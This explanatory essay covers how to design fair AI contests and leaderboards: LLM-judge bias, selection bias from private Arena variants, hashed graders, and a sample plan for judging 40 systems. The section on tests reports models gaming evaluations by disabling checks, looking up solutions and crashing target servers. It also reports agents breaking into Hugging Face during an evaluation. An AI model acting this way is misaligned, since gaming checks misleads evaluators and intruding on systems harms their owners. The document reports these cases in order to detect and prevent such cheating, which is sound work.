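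Fresh data help more when people do the judging. In the WSDM Cup, another LMSYS contest on Kaggle about predicting users' votes, the organisers scored predictions on conversations collected after the deadline. No team could have seen those votes, though teams could still learn users' general tastes.

Pavão warns of "circular reasoning" when a grader resembles the contestants or has learned from similar data. He cites the Auto-Survey Challenge of 2023, where programs wrote scientific surveys and ChatGPT did some of the scoring. The organisers reported that ChatGPT tended to grade its own work higher than people's work. Keeping the survey topics secret would not have prevented this bias.

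### Development and final phases

Many contests have a development phase, in which teams see their scores and improve their systems, and a final phase on new items without feedback. The final phase addresses overfitting, in which a team tunes its system to quirks of the development items. The risk seems modest in ordinary contests. Pavão cites a study of 120 Kaggle competitions in which such overfitting was uncommon.

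Separate phases offer much less protection against a biased grader. Suppose a team discovers in the development phase that the judge gives five extra points for bulleted lists. If the same judge scores the final phase, the team gets the five points again. Its two scores agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the bias.

To expose the bonus, the organiser has to change the grader or use human judges for the final phase. Hiding only the prompt isn't enough, because the null model succeeded against a secret prompt. A judge from another maker is better, though it will share some of the first one's errors. Changing the grader also makes development scores a poorer guide for honest teams, who may feel that the organiser changed the task.

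Pavão also recommends using the first phase as a filter to reduce what he calls "organizer overfitting", in which the organiser picks a winner that was merely lucky. This becomes more likely with more contestants and noisier scores. Keeping only the best few entries for a fresh final test reduces the risk, but it is hard to know how many to keep. A cautious organiser can keep every entry that beats a baseline system supplied at the start.

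Very small score differences can decide prizes. In a Kaggle contest on detecting wheat in photographs, the third-place entry won a share of $15,000, while the fourth, 0.0001 behind, won nothing. Adding test items makes scores more precise, but each additional decimal place requires 100 times as many items.

### Selection among many entries

A team can also create its own luck by entering many variants and keeping the best score. If *n* variants are equally good and their scores contain normally distributed noise, the best score will on average be too high by this amount:

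expected excess = *E(n)* × standard deviation of the noise

*E(n)* is the expected value of the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a noise level of 11 points, the results are:

| Variants entered | *E(n)* | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points |
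| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points |

Among 27 equally good variants, the top score is about two standard deviations above their true level. If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain from picking the top scorer is real, as in re-ranking.

A limit on submissions reduces this excess. It also restricts how much a team can learn about a secret grader, since every score gives some information about what the grader rewards. However, a strict limit disadvantages teams whose first entry contains a bug, and the organiser has to check that nobody enters under several names. Teams can also still test drafts against a public grader on their own computers.

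### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Developers could see the scores of their private variants and publish only the model they chose. Google had 10 private variants between January and March 2025, while the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

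One Cohere model, entered twice under different names to measure the role of chance, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±21 points, which corresponds to the noise level of 11 in the table, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17 points. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model.

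The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula above, that implies noise of about 5 points, so the two sides disagree mostly about the spread.

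The operators also point out that new votes correct the error, because votes cast after a developer has chosen its variant did not influence the choice. If the published score used only those votes, it would not have this selection bias. With equal numbers of old and new votes, about half of the bias would remain. New votes serve the same purpose as new test items in a final phase.

A leaderboard can't correct for an entry that differs from the released product. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes a statement in which the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference. The operators added the public version to the leaderboard and promised to change their rules.

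In their reply to Singh and colleagues, the operators said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. Under the leaderboard's later rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* of April 2026 and the newer *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until it has "enough" new votes. A developer that wants a score published before the official release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested.

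Both versions still set no fixed limit on private variants, and Arena still gives the results to the developer privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. In the table above, that cap would cut the excess from 22 points to 9. It would also limit developers that use Arena to choose between unfinished models, which Arena regards as a benefit of the service.

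Running more private variants also brings in more data. When the researchers ran three variants instead of one, the share of Arena's prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

To see what such data are worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge:

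| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, didn't improve. LMArena replied that a result on Arena-Hard, which uses fixed questions and a machine judge, is not evidence about its own leaderboard. That objection is fair, since no people voted in this experiment, but the result is directly relevant to contests with LLM judges. People would have to judge the same answers to determine whether the model learned to answer such questions better or only to answer in a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

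### Publishing the grader

Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, which lets outsiders find faults. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, showed that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model comes first on Chatbot Arena. They also found that rankings by LLM judges weren't systematically more or less sensitive to such removals than rankings by crowds of people.

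Developers can train their models against a published grader. In July 2026, Arena introduced rankings by reward models trained on millions of user preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. If developers could download such a reward model, they could optimise for it directly, but without access, outsiders have to trust Arena that the model has no serious bias.

Secrecy doesn't always prevent tuning either. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines evaluators that hide part of their procedure, and counts Chatbot Arena among them. It warns that models can still overfit to the formats and subjects popular there.

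A reasonable compromise is to publish a hash of the grader's name, prompt and settings before the contest and reveal the details after the deadline, as Bittensor's validators do with their weights. This shows that the organiser didn't choose the grader after seeing the results. Because the grader is then public, the organiser needs a new one for the next round, and anyone running a standing leaderboard has to divide it into rounds to use this method.

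The organiser can also require teams to disclose which metrics, reward models and LLM judges they used to train their systems, filter data or choose between drafts. Disclosure doesn't remove metric interference, but it helps the organiser pick a final grader that no team has used and interpret suspicious scores. The WMT25 organisers knew from the teams' own accounts how many had used metrics to re-rank drafts. However, organisers can rarely verify such statements, and teams that build on someone else's model may not know which graders influenced it.

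### Tests, proofs and later outcomes

Some tasks don't need a judge. Tests can check a program, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof written in its language. An organiser can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. These methods don't reward flattery or length, but they can assess only part of most open-ended tasks, and waiting for outcomes can take months. A proof assistant also can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

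Tests can reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with a test suite, that people checked before release. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026, which Epoch AI summarises in *SWE-bench Verified*. Among 138 problems that models often failed to solve, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other problems, because OpenAI audited the ones on which models did worst. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

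Tests can also accept solutions they should reject. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman looked for cheating in the records of tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. They count a model as cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule.

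Models can cheat by looking up the solution or by gaming the grader. On SWE-bench Verified, some models found later versions of the code online, and some disabled checks that their programs would have failed. They cheated successfully the first way in at least 0.1% of the records and the second way in at least 0.2%. On a cybersecurity test, models cheated successfully in 4.8% of the records by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

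These rates are low, but they are minimums, and small differences can decide a contest. More capable models may also cheat more. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* describes an experiment in which researchers made the tasks impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally did so more often. OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

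NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that evaluators cut off internet access, state the rules clearly and add tests hidden from the system. Each of these measures has drawbacks. For example, a system without internet access can't consult documentation as an engineer would, so its score may understate what it can do in practice.

NIST also suggests using LLMs to search the records for cheating, or to fail any attempt that breaks the rules. This brings back the machine judge that the tests had replaced, but with a narrower question to answer. Arena made a similar change, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It had used simple rules to decide whether an AI agent's computer commands had failed through the agent's own mistake. The rules counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures, so Arena replaced them with an LLM judge in October 2026.

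### A plan for 40 systems

For a task like translation, the organiser still needs judgement, and the rules above have to work together. Suppose 40 teams each enter one system and the organiser has 500 new passages, of which it reserves 200 for human judging. A workable plan is:

1. Before the contest, the organiser publishes the hash of an ordered list of five graders, together with all the rules below. None of the graders is a contestant.
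2. In the development phase, teams get one score a week on other passages from a different, public grader.
3. Each team submits its final system and declares which graders it used. The organiser takes the first three graders on the list that no team has declared.
4. A program removes empty translations and those in the wrong language. The three graders then score every system on 300 passages, and the average, out of 100, is its machine score.
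5. People judge a sample of these translations to measure the graders' error, which determines the cut-off.
6. People judge the systems above the cut-off on the 200 reserved passages, without knowing which system produced which translation.

For step 5, the organiser draws four systems at random from the top 12 in the machine ranking, four from the middle 14 and four from the bottom 14. Three people judge 50 translations from each system. For every system, the organiser subtracts the average human score from the average machine score on the same translations. These differences matter only to the extent that they vary between systems, because machine graders that are equally generous to every system don't change the ranking.

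Suppose the per-system differences have a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Some of that spread is due to chance, because 50 translations are a small sample. If the difference on a single translation has a standard deviation of 15 points, chance contributes 15 / √50 ≈ 2.1 points. The graders' own error then has a standard deviation of √(3.3² − 2.1²) ≈ 2.5 points per system.

The cut-off depends on the gap between two systems, and both scores contain this error:

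standard deviation of the error in a gap = √2 × 2.5 ≈ 3.5 points

Chance variation over the 300 passages raises this to about 3.7, so two standard deviations are 7.4 points. An estimate from only 12 systems could easily be off by a quarter, so the organiser raises the margin to 9. Every system within 9 points of the best system whose team declared no use of a similar grader goes through to human judging. Otherwise, one inflated score at the top could push honest rivals below the cut-off.

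If the errors are roughly normal, the chance that a given equally good rival gets more than 9 points ahead of the best system is under 1%. The chance that at least one rival does so is higher when many systems are nearly equal. Losing one of those systems then matters less for finding a good winner, though it matters just as much to its team.

Very large errors are probably more common than under a normal distribution, as the Egyptian Arabic results at WMT25 showed. The organiser therefore also admits any system that even one grader ranks in its top three, and any system that the people in step 5 rated unexpectedly highly. These additions reduce the risk of excluding a strong system but don't remove it. If all three graders wrongly put a strong system in the lower 28, it has an 8 in 28 (29%) chance of being among the eight sampled there.

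Suppose eight systems are within the margin and three more get in as exceptions. At the pace of WMT25's annotators, the work would be:

| Stage | Systems | Passages per system | Verdicts | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring by three graders | 40 | 300 | 36,000 | – |
| Human check of the graders | 12 | 50 | 1,800 | 36 |
| Human judging of the shortlist | 11 | 200 | 6,600 | 131 |

Having three people judge all 40 systems on the 200 reserved passages would take about 475 hours instead of 167. At the prices Popov and colleagues reported, each LLM grader would cost less than $500.

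Only the human scores on the reserved passages decide the winner. If the difference between two systems on the same passage has a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error over 200 passages is 20 / √200 ≈ 1.4, so a lead of less than about 3 points could be luck. The organiser can publish a rank spread with each score, as Arena does, to show the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. If the top two systems are closer than 3 points, the rules from step 1 should already specify whether they share the prize or are compared again on new passages.
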